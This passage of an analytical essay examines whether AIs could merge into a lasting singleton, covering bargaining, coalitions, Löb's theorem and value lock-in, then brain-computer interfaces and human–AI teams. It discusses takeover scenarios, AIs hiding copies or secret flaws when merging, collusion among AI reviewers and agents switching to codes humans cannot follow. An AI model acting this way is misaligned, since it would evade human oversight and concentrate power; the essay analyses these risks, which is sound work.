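Several AIs could form a singleton by agreeing to become one agent, without any of them defeating or outgrowing the others. The fourth premise of the argument from AI is that a singleton, however it forms, remains one agent. Both forming a singleton by agreement and remaining one depend on how far an AI can trust another mind, including a later version of itself.

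### Splitting resources and merging goals

Suppose two AIs, A and B, compete for resources worth 100. A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and B a 40 per cent chance, and the fighting would destroy a quarter of the resources. A can then expect 45 from war and B can expect 30. If they instead divide the resources in proportion to their chances of winning, A gets 60 and B gets 40, so both do better by bargaining.

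Some writers call this kind of deal between superintelligences a value handshake. *What is a "value handshake"?* describes two forms. The AIs can divide the universe according to their strength, or they can merge into one AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals. If they merge, they no longer have to use resources to guard against each other.

A merged AI can also use resources better. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 50 units of metal and 50 of energy between them. A values each unit of metal at 1.5 and energy at 0.5, while B's values are the reverse. A 60–40 split of everything is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. A merged successor that weights A's goal at 0.6 and B's at 0.4 would spend all the metal on A's goal and all the energy on B's, which is worth 75 to each. A and B could get the same result by trading, but they would have to keep enforcing the trade.

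A successor that gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4 does not necessarily split resources 60–40. If A and B want the same resource and value every unit at 1, the successor gains 0.6 from each unit it spends on A's goal and only 0.4 from each unit it spends on B's, so it spends everything on A's goal. B refuses to merge because it could have expected 30 from war. The same weights would produce an exact 60–40 split if each AI cared equally about every doubling of its resources. Whether a simple merger works therefore depends on how much each AI values additional resources as its share grows, as well as on what it wants.

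Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave an example in which no split of resources could satisfy both AIs. One AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, the other wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples, and neither values anything less. A successor that adds the two goals would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would never agree to create it. The AIs could instead draw lots and build a successor with the winner's goal. But an AI that maximises expected value never strictly prefers a lottery to the better of its two prizes, so the merged AI would have no reason of its own to hold the draw. Dai concluded that AIs that represent groups may not fit standard decision theory.

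Different beliefs cause a similar problem. In Dai's second example, two AIs are each 90 per cent sure of the combination to a lock, but they believe in different combinations. The contents are worth 3 to each AI and an attempt costs 2. Separately, each AI expects an attempt to return 2.7, which is more than the cost, so it makes one. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance. It would expect an attempt to return only 1.35, which is less than the cost, so it would try neither.

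*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that fixed weights are unsuitable when the parties have different beliefs. Its solution gives more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predict what happens. If parties A and B start with weights of 60 and 40, and something happens that A thought 10 per cent likely and B thought 50 per cent likely, their weights become 23 and 77. Both can accept this rule in advance because each expects its own predictions to be better. The party that predicts worse will regret the deal, so the merger works only if neither can undo it.

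### What could prevent a merger

The AIs first have to agree on each side's chance of winning a war. For example, A and B might have 100 units of resources to divide, and both know that a war would destroy a quarter of them. If A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, A expects 60 units from fighting and B expects 45. Together they will demand at least 105 units, so they might fight despite the losses. Inspecting each other's forces could settle the disagreement, but it could also reveal weaknesses to attack. And if shares depend on military strength, each AI has a reason to build weapons before the talks begin.

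The AIs also need goals they can combine. The examples above treat a goal as a formula that one AI can read and add to its own. Today's AI systems have no such formula. Whatever goals they have are spread across billions of weights, and nobody can reliably read them. Two AIs could instead train a successor together while monitoring each other, but they would have to solve the alignment problem themselves to give it the goals they had agreed on.

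Each AI must then be sure that the other has really merged. An AI could hide a copy of itself, keep some resources outside the deal or leave a secret flaw in the successor. If the successor shuts down both original AIs, an AI that kept a hidden copy has an advantage over one that didn't.

In a keynote talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave reasons to think that AIs will be better than people at acting as one agent. They could pass internal states to one another directly, where people have to use words. They could also inspect one another's code and thoughts, remember every past betrayal and plan over much longer periods, so they would gain less by cheating. These possible advantages don't show that a digital mind can verify the goals of another that is at least as clever and is trying to deceive it.

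Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that greater capability brings cooperation. Developers mostly train and test AI in a world that doesn't respond to it. Once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it, and the patterns it learned stop holding. In an invented example, three restaurant booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a table even though some tables are empty. Every system does its own job well, and making them all more capable could worsen the problem because they would exploit each other faster.

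Some evidence comes from real algorithms. Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being designed to collude. Interactions between automated traders contributed to the Flash Crash, a sudden fall in American share prices in 2010. These cases show little about superintelligence, since none of the systems could inspect another's code, sign a contract or rewrite its own goals. But they are a reason not to assume that separate AIs will either coordinate well or stay independent by default.

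### Whether weaker AIs would restrain the strongest

Millidge expects weaker AIs to ally against any AI that threatens to take over, and compares this to evolution. When one species becomes very common, others gain more by evolving ways to counter it, so its advantage shrinks. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet no single kind has replaced the rest. The comparison is limited because a species of plankton can't notice that it is winning and plan to eliminate its competitors before they adapt.

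A leader can be stronger than each rival without being stronger than all of them together. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of all power and three rivals have 20 per cent each. The three can stop the leader if they act together. But if the leader's power grows by 10 per cent a year and theirs by 5 per cent, the leader overtakes their combined strength in the ninth year. They must act before then, although each would prefer the others to bear the burden.

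The leader can also win over a rival by offering it a larger share. Suppose any side with more than half of the power can take everything. If the three rivals win together and share equally, each gets a third. The leader can offer one of them 40 per cent and keep 60. The other two can then win that rival back with 45 per cent and split the remaining 55 instead of getting nothing. Whatever the division, some group can make a better offer, so alliances keep shifting as long as members can leave them.

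Shifting alliances can preserve a balance of power for a long time, but binding agreements would end it. The first majority group to merge its goals irrevocably could defeat everyone else and become a singleton. The same skill at cooperating that would help AIs resist a leader would therefore also help them form a dominant agent themselves. Langley's coalition model does not include this danger.

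Millidge accepts much of this. On this view, human empires stay small because rulers have to rely on other people. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer a province risks a coup, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. AIs might combine into "super-minds", much as single cells combined into animals, and joining the largest might become more attractive than staying outside. Millidge concedes that this could recreate the singleton, and that a world might drift into that state because it could not leave once it had entered. The minds might also behave like slime moulds, whose cells gather for some purposes and then separate.

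A super-mind that grew by persuading others to join would have to partly serve their values, so its goals would be less arbitrary than those of an AI that won by force. This protects only those with enough bargaining power to be worth recruiting. People might have very little by then, and their interests might depend on whether some of the AIs involved in the bargaining cared about them. In the earlier example, an AI that cared about people and had a 40 per cent chance of winning could secure 40 per cent of the resources for its goals.

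Eric Drexler described a world with less reason for such contests in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text, designing a chip or training another AI. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, including improving AI, without any of them having long-term plans for the world. He also argues that even very capable systems need not collude, because developers can give them different training, information and tasks, and have them check one another's work.

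The strength of this proposal depends on how much the systems really differ. Suppose five AIs review a dangerous plan, and each has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it. All five stay silent only about 3 per cent of the time if they decide independently, but half the time if they are copies that always decide alike. In 2026 a few companies' models do much of the world's AI work, so many apparently separate services may share the same flaws. AI is also moving away from narrow services. Customers want agents that can take on long, open-ended jobs, and some AI already completes research with little supervision.

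Whether a balance or a shared settlement is more likely depends mainly on what AIs can verify about each other. AIs that can count each other's chips and weapons but can't check each other's goals could keep a treaty but couldn't merge. That is the situation in 2026, so a balance is more likely at first. If AIs later learn to verify goals, a settlement would become more likely, because merging would end the need to defend themselves against one another. But the settlement would permanently replace the balance only if the merged AIs could remain one agent.

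### The argument that no singleton can last

*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) points out that no agency could survive the heat death of the universe, when there would be no usable energy left to process information. Taken literally, Bostrom's requirement that a singleton can prevent any threat to itself is therefore impossible to meet. But a singleton that lasted 10,000 years would be permanent enough for the people living under it.

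*God Hates Singletons* (2023), a Palladium essay by the magazine's editor-at-large, Wolf Tivy, gives reasons to expect a much earlier end. Tivy accepts that AI might improve itself very quickly, but denies that any mind or state can make itself fully unified and keep its values stable.

Tivy's first premise is that values lose their meaning as the world changes. Tivy thinks the American ideal of liberty has become ambiguous, futile or even harmful since the eighteenth century, partly because of its success. A singleton would change the world much faster, so its values would soon refer to things that no longer existed or had changed beyond recognition. An AI told to protect people, for example, would have to decide whether an emulated mind or a heavily altered human counted as a person.

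This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fix good values in place. It is a weaker objection to singletons, because Bostrom's definition requires lasting supremacy, not lasting values. A world government could rewrite its constitution every century and remain a singleton. Some goals would also survive great changes in the world. An AI could keep preventing others from building a rival even if it had to revise almost all its other goals.

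The second premise is that a singleton would split into factions. A large agent needs specialised parts, and Tivy argues that armies, industries and intelligence agencies have conflicting practical interests even when they agree on ultimate values. The agent would also have to test some of its ideas by building them. One part might develop an industrial economy and another an ecological one, and the two would then compete for space and resources. States can unite such factions against an outside enemy, but a singleton has none. Tivy therefore expects its parts to seek independence from one another and sometimes go to war.

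Tivy's examples come from human institutions, whose members have careers, families and ambitions of their own. Two copies of an AI that wanted only to maximise the same goal would have no reason to fight over who pursued it. If they disagreed about the best method, they could run a trial and accept the result. The premise is more convincing if specialised parts of an AI acquire their own goals. Developers already train AI systems by rewarding success at particular tasks, and an AI that trained its own parts this way might produce a military branch that cared about military strength for its own sake.

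Even then, factions don't always end a singleton. A democratic world republic would have parties and rival ministries, but it would remain a singleton as long as no province could leave or overthrow it. A singleton's survival depends on how often a serious breakaway would succeed. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it needs an annual risk of collapse below one in a million. If it has 1,000 semi-independent parts, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away in a given year, the first breakaway comes after about 1,000 years on average.

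The third premise in Tivy's Palladium essay is that mathematics prevents a mind from fully understanding itself. Tivy cites several results about self-reference, including the theorems of Gödel and Löb, and takes them to suggest that the political instability of human institutions has a mathematical basis. If all three premises hold, superhuman agents will compete endlessly, and Tivy expects this to lead to human extinction even without a singleton.

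### What Löb's theorem shows about self-trust

Löb's theorem is about formal proof systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. Let φ be any statement, and write □φ for "the system can prove φ". The theorem is:

If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if the system can prove φ, then φ is true, so it expresses trust in the system's proofs of φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove this formula only if it can already prove φ.

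The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to □ψ → φ. The system can reason as follows:

1. If I can prove ψ, I can prove □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent. I can also prove □ψ, by checking my proof of ψ. From these I can prove φ, so □ψ → □φ.
2. I trust my proofs of φ, so □φ → φ. Together with the first step, this gives □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so I have now proved ψ.
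4. Having proved ψ, I can prove □ψ, and the second step then gives φ.

Suppose an AI will switch on a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor uses the same proof system and takes any action it proves safe. The AI therefore has to prove, for every action, that the action is safe if the successor can prove it safe. By Löb's theorem, the AI could then prove that every action is safe, including launching every nuclear missile on Earth, so the proof system would be worthless as a guide to safety.

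The AI can avoid the problem by giving its successor a slightly weaker proof system, which its own system can prove sound. But that successor must give its own successor a weaker system still, and so on until the systems are too weak to be useful. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that only thinks and leaves the original AI to act. This is much easier, because the original can judge each conclusion separately instead of approving all the successor's future judgements in advance. But it makes the original a bottleneck, which defeats much of the purpose of building a cleverer successor.

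Researchers can also avoid the obstacle by changing the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about self-referring sentences. It constructs two logics that avoid the problem by giving up some of the usual assumptions. The obstacle therefore depends on particular assumptions about reasoning, and an AI need not satisfy all of them.

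The theorem falls short of establishing Tivy's conclusion mainly because a mind can rely on something without proving it. Companies replace an AI model after testing its successor, and people trust their own judgement tomorrow without a formal guarantee. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent needs confidence that its future self will pursue its goals intelligently, even though it can't predict exactly what that self will do. Results in proof-based settings cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop looking once they find a good enough option.

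In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. They ask when an agent wouldn't want to change how its later self decides, and sketch proofs for agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the most realistic case, the agent knows what rule its later self will follow but not what it will do.

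The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must not be rewarded or punished for how it thinks, and each self-modification may change only one response to one situation. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They regard the results as a starting point, but the work shows that self-trust isn't mathematically impossible. It also counts against Tivy's claim that researchers had given up. In *Seeking Collaborators* (November 2024), Demski was still recruiting people to work on the problem, though without funding.

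An agent can fail to cooperate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a green or a red button, loses its memory of the choice and then chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that its other self presses green is less than one-third, it can expect more money from pressing red. Both selves have the same goal, but they can end up with $5 instead of $10 because each expects the other to press red. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a similar case, in which an agent's successive selves keep punishing one another because none would gain by being the only one to stop.

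The agent could avoid this by choosing one policy for both presses in advance. A singleton couldn't plan every decision in advance, but it could give all its copies common rules for the situations most likely to divide them. Sharing a goal is therefore not quite enough for unity, as Tivy says, but the remaining problem is coordination, and it doesn't have to lead to war.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such obstacles limit recursive self-improvement without ruling it out, and suggests that an AI could trust its successors approximately and for a limited period. Small risks would still add up. An AI that modifies itself 10,000 times, with a one-in-10,000 chance of corrupting its goals each time, has only a 37 per cent chance of keeping them. But a singleton has no rivals to keep up with, so it could change itself rarely or not at all.

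### Whether digital minds could lock in their values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep an institution faithful to a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. Human institutions change because their members die, forget and teach the next generation imperfectly. A digital mind doesn't have to age, and it can be copied exactly, backed up in many places and restored after damage.

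Keeping several copies of an AI makes accidental changes very unlikely to last. If five copies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption, the chance that a majority fail is about one in 100,000. As long as most copies are sound, they can repair the others. Overseers can also use copies to detect drift. If an AI has learned a great deal over a century, they can restart the original version, explain the situation and ask whether it approves of what the later one is doing. Human states have no equivalent, since nobody can consult the people who wrote an old constitution.

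This partly answers Tivy's first premise. A restarted original could interpret its own values in a changed world, so the singleton wouldn't have to depend on an old text. But the original might not understand the new world without extensive teaching, and that teaching could change its values. Its answer might also depend on how the later AI described the situation. If the values were unclear on a question from the start, every copy could agree on an answer that the designers would have rejected.

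Copying helps less with flaws that all the copies share. A trick that persuades one copy to abandon its goal would probably persuade the rest, and a majority vote would then confirm the mistake. A singleton could protect itself by using several different designs to check one another, but Tivy expects factions to begin among parts that think differently. Nobody knows how well a superintelligence could manage this trade-off between resisting a common failure and avoiding internal disagreement.

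Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people might deliberately create such an institution. They would write a constitution, align an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give the AGI the power to do so. The essay lists other developments that could make today's choices persist, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the arrival of immortal beings. It expresses limited confidence that any of this will happen, but argues that the chance is high enough to justify trying to influence the outcome.

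This route assumes that the AGI's designers have solved alignment. If they haven't, the AGI might enforce something other than the constitution, and its backups would preserve the error. A misaligned AI that wanted to lock in its own goals would also have to align its successors with them. It could reduce the risk of failure by copying itself exactly and accepting slower progress, an option that people who start without an aligned AI don't have.

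Distance would eventually make even a carefully maintained singleton hard to hold together. Light takes about a twentieth of a second to cross the Earth's diameter, but 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, and a message to the nearest star system and its reply would take almost nine years. Millidge argues that an AI could not control a colony that far away as part of one mind, so it would have to send a successor and trust it to keep the same values. Millidge compares parts of an AI that start to reproduce for their own benefit to cancer cells in a body. An AI that could not prevent this might decide not to send colonies, and remain dominant within a smaller territory.

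## Brain-computer interfaces and human–AI teams as ways to keep pace

The best-known proposal for helping people keep pace with AI is the brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. People can also work in teams with AI without such a device, in the hope that the team does better than AI alone.

### The case for merging

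Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 and has said its long-term purpose is to make people "symbiotic with AI". He thinks people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow to convey what the brain has to communicate. In a 2017 interview quoted in Bashkansky (2026), *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Musk compared a closely connected AI to the cortex and its user to the limbic system, an older part of the brain involved in emotion. People don't regard their own cortex as a rival, even though it does most of their reasoning.

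The comparison leaves out why the cortex and the rest of the brain work together. The cortex can't survive on its own, and both evolved in bodies that lived or died as a unit, whereas an AI can run without its user.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so people and AI should become "one team". He thought a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and that phones and social media had already begun it. He feared that humanity would otherwise be a "biological bootloader", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. But connecting an AI to a person doesn't give it that person's goals, so the AI would still need to be aligned. The team might also include few people. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, expects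 rich technologists to keep the most advanced forms of merging for themselves.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has one of the most ambitious timetables. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicted that tiny robots would link the human cortex to computers in the 2030s and that merging with AI would expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

The forum post *We have to Upgrade* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, that unenhanced people will lose control of it soon afterwards, and that any alignment will be unstable. It adds that even an obedient AI would give bad people much more power. The post concludes that people have a good future only if they become superintelligent themselves. It estimates that this will take about 15 years but that people have only about six years of control left, so enhancement would arrive about nine years too late unless somebody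 speeds it up or slows AI down.

One person who replied thought 15 years was far too optimistic, since ethical reviews and human trials could take that long even for a method that already worked in chimpanzees. Another had left a neuroscience doctorate after concluding that AI would arrive before enhancement. They thought extra effort would do more to delay the loss of control than to speed up enhancement research.

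### How the devices work and who has them

Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. Electrodes record these pulses while a paralysed person repeatedly tries to move a hand. Software learns which patterns go with which movements, then uses new patterns to move a cursor. Speech implants use attempted movements of the lips, tongue and larynx to identify likely sounds, which a language model converts into likely words.

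Vance's magazine article *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, describes Neuralink's first human operation in January 2024. A surgeon removed a piece of Noland Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016 and had operated a screen with a stick held in his mouth. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

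Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by November 2026. Its implant is still experimental, but that month the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the late stage that provides the main evidence for approving a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, may be eligible.

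Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies of controlling a computer or robotic arm and of decoding speech, and a planned study of restoring vision. In the speech study, the implant has turned a participant's imagined speech into audible words in the voice they had before falling ill (Myle, *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*). All of these studies are for people with disabilities, and none aims to raise a healthy person's abilities.

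The number of participants grew from one to 30 in 34 months, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a million people would have the implant by about 2035. This projection is generous, since healthy people would need a reason to have brain surgery.

Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound, which reaches deep into tissue, together with molecules that interact with nerve cells, and hopes to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman, in a personal capacity, among the founders, along with the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman.

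Shapiro's earlier research suggests how this might work. Some microbes make gas-filled protein shells that reflect ultrasound. If scientists give other cells the genes for these shells, an ultrasound scanner can detect those cells. An interface would need molecules whose response to ultrasound changed with nerve activity, and a safe way to get them, or their genes, into a person's brain. Ultrasound can also follow blood flow without added molecules, and the founders have used this to predict monkeys' intended movements. But blood flow takes seconds to respond to nerve activity. OpenAI described Merge Labs as a research lab with a long-term mission and announced no product, human trial or transmission rate.

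Conduit, the company that Bashkansky left OpenAI to join, is working on a headband that turns thoughts into text without surgery. The company records people's brain activity while they write and trains a model to predict text with a similar meaning. The predictions improve with the logarithm of the hours of recordings, so if going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours brings a certain gain, the next gain of the same size takes another 90,000 hours. Bashkansky compares the current stage of the work to language models at the time of GPT-2.

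Bashkansky expects context to make up for a weak brain signal, much as a map helps correct a noisy GPS reading. A language model with access to a user's screen can often predict the user's next request without any brain signal. Tests therefore need to measure how much adding the signal improves these predictions, because good predictions from context alone could be mistaken for brain decoding.

### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

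Musk's argument assumes that people think much faster than they can communicate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that thought is far slower than he imagines. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, the amount needed to answer a yes-or-no question, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Other demanding tasks, including video games and memory contests, give similar results, although the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

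The same conversion from text to bits shows how the devices compare:

| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Listening to clear narration | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Implant that decodes handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes speech | 62 words a minute | 5 |

These implant results date from 2021 and 2023. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second by selecting squares on a grid, but that test counts bits differently, so the figure isn't strictly comparable. Implants are therefore approaching the speed of ordinary hands, which would greatly help people who can't use theirs but would not make anyone faster than a healthy typist.

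Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that people think much faster than they can communicate. A person could think any of about a thousand different thoughts in the next second, which feels like being able to think them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone could handle. The investment firm Social Capital uses the same figure to argue for a faster link, comparing people to a fast internet connection that can reply only through an old modem. But a faster link would help only if the brain had more information to send.

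Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving partly tests whether people think faster than they can speak or type, because competitors memorise the cube before they start solving it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. That is only slightly faster than a typist, even though the competitor did not have to produce the solution at the same time.

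The estimate is contested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which carries much more information. The paper also gives higher figures for language: 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. The typing estimate accounts for everything that makes a text predictable, while the speech estimate accounts only for how well one syllable predicts the next. Even if the higher figures are right, they raise the limit only about fourfold, far less than Musk's argument needs.

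In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second for human thought but defends devices that record much more. He compares them to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate that takes only a few bits to transmit. He also calculates that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second, and says paralysed people want to move and see for themselves instead of having a machine do it for them. These are good reasons to build better medical implants, but they don't support the case that implants could help people keep pace with AI, and Angle suggests that our thinking may be the part of us most in need of replacement.

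Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes three meanings of "bandwidth": how many signals a device records, how much of the brain's activity software can decode from them, and how much a person means to express. The first two can diverge, as they did for Neuralink's first patient, Arbaugh. Some of his implant's threads slipped out of his brain within weeks, leaving fewer working electrodes. His performance fell, but it rose above its earlier level after the company changed its software.

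The third quantity is harder to raise. People have words in mind that they are only reading, imagining or deciding not to say, so an interface has to wait for them to choose and confirm. Jiang expects large gains at first, especially for people with damaged nerves, and then sharply diminishing ones. But all the measurements so far come from people using their natural bodies, and Jiang does not rule out a faster inner stream that nobody has measured.

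Conduit illustrates what it hopes its headband will do with a scene set in 2027. Bashkansky looks at a graph, some paragraphs and some equations for ten seconds each, and the headband turns the resulting thoughts into 48 words of instructions. That is 8 bits per second, slightly slower than an expert typist. The user wouldn't have to put the thoughts into words, which could save effort and make it easier to direct several AIs at once. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* is too dismissive when it calls telepathy at talking speed "rather useless", but this convenience won't be enough to keep pace with an AI that improves every few months.

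Interfaces meant to get information into the brain faster face a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, that screens already send information straight into the brain. A screen can show a 500-word page in a fraction of a second, but a person reading non-fiction at the average 238 words a minute needs about two minutes to take it in. A faster interface would have to connect new knowledge to what the person already believes and can do, and nobody knows how the brain stores any of this. Physical skills are even harder to transfer because they depend on the learner's own muscles and reflexes, so a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would not fit somebody else's hands.

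AIs don't share these limits. Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents, speaking English, learned that they were both AIs and switched to a code of modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. An interface might let a person join such a conversation, but they would still need time to understand it.

### What faster people would achieve

Even if an interface did make people faster, the benefit would depend on how much of the work they do. Let h be the share of the original working time that goes into tasks people keep, s the factor by which those people speed up, and a the speed of AI relative to an unenhanced person. If the tasks have to follow one another, the whole job speeds up by

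1 / (h/s + (1 − h)/a)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If people do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the job gets at most ten times faster. Tripling human speed raises the limit to only 30. The table compares this mixed system with one in which AI does everything:

| Speed of AI | People do a tenth | People do a tenth, three times as fast | AI does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
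| 10 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 24 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 29 | 1,000 |

Suppose people do 10 per cent of a mixed team's work and enhancement triples their speed. While AI is ten times as fast as unenhanced people, the team stays close to a fully automated competitor. Once AI is 1,000 times as fast, the team takes 34 times as long as that competitor. Reducing people's share of the work to 1 per cent would speed the team up more than enhancement does, and it requires no surgery. Competition would therefore push developers to remove people from the work before enhancing them.

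A better interface speeds up only part of what people do. If they spend a fifth of their time reading and typing, and an interface makes both instantaneous, the limit rises from 10 to 12.5. They spend the rest of their time thinking, which Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, describes as the bottleneck.

The second difficulty is that enhancement usually gives a single gain, while AI keeps improving. If AI's ability doubles every D months, a one-off gain by a factor of g keeps people level for an extra

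D × log₂(g)

months. The efficiency with which AI runs research experiments has recently doubled every three months, so doubling human ability would buy three months at that rate. A tenfold gain would buy ten months, and a thousandfold gain two and a half years. If AI's doubling time shrinks, each gain buys less. To stay level for good, people would have to keep improving as fast as AI does.

No single scale measures human and AI ability, so these figures apply to one skill at a time. The best AI is already 2.3 times as efficient at designing experiments as the best human expert that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, and that expert would still be slightly behind after becoming twice as efficient. People may have much more time before AI overtakes them in other skills, such as choosing which problem to study.

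Kitamura (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about control in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*. Kitamura assumes that a decision is a person's own only if the person's brain does the processing that settles it. A machine can supply information, but only as fast as the brain can handle it. People's capacity for genuine consent is therefore limited, however powerful the attached machine, and AI that improves exponentially will exceed that limit.

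Kitamura proposes raising the ceiling by adding organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, though larger organoids might do more to change who the person is. The model simply assumes that such tissue can add useful capacity without limit. The model's ceiling is more believable than this assumption, but it matters most if people have to approve each decision separately. A person could instead set a general policy and check a sample of the results, as the head of a large organisation does.

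### How well human–AI teams perform

A team can be better than its best member if the members are good at different things. Chess was an early example. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with chess programs. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with machines could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

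Human–computer teams lost their advantage in chess when programs became so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, nearly every game now ends in a draw. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* calls the time when people with AI beat AI alone a "cyborg period", and expects each field to have one before AI works best by itself.

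The largest body of evidence on human–AI teams comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding AI helped when the person was better at the task, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. The losses came mainly from tasks that required a decision, such as spotting fake reviews. Creative tasks looked more promising, but only about a tenth of the results came from them.

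A person who can overrule an AI can make its decisions worse. For example, if an AI answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 70 per cent correctly, with independent errors, they will disagree on 34 per cent of the questions. The AI will be right in 79 per cent of those disagreements, so the person improves on the AI only by correctly judging who is right in more than 79 per cent of them. Settling every disagreement by tossing a coin would reduce accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent.

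In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult cases, compared with 74 per cent for those with conventional references. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent, so the doctors who could consult it often didn't use the better answers available to them.

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 the research group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on real tasks in software they knew well. With AI tools they took 19 per cent longer, but afterwards they thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI programming tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown itself may no longer apply.

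Jaffe and Sherburn's study comes closest to the work that matters in an AI race. Its human experts already worked with a coding AI, and replacing the expert with a second AI made the team more efficient. For well-defined experiments, the period when human–AI teams outperform AI alone may therefore be ending, at least for people who work with AI through an ordinary screen.

These results don't mean that people should leave every team. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or speed on tasks with known answers. A person may also be there to notice that an AI is pursuing the wrong goal, which those measurements don't cover.

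### Cyborg horses and what a defender can answer

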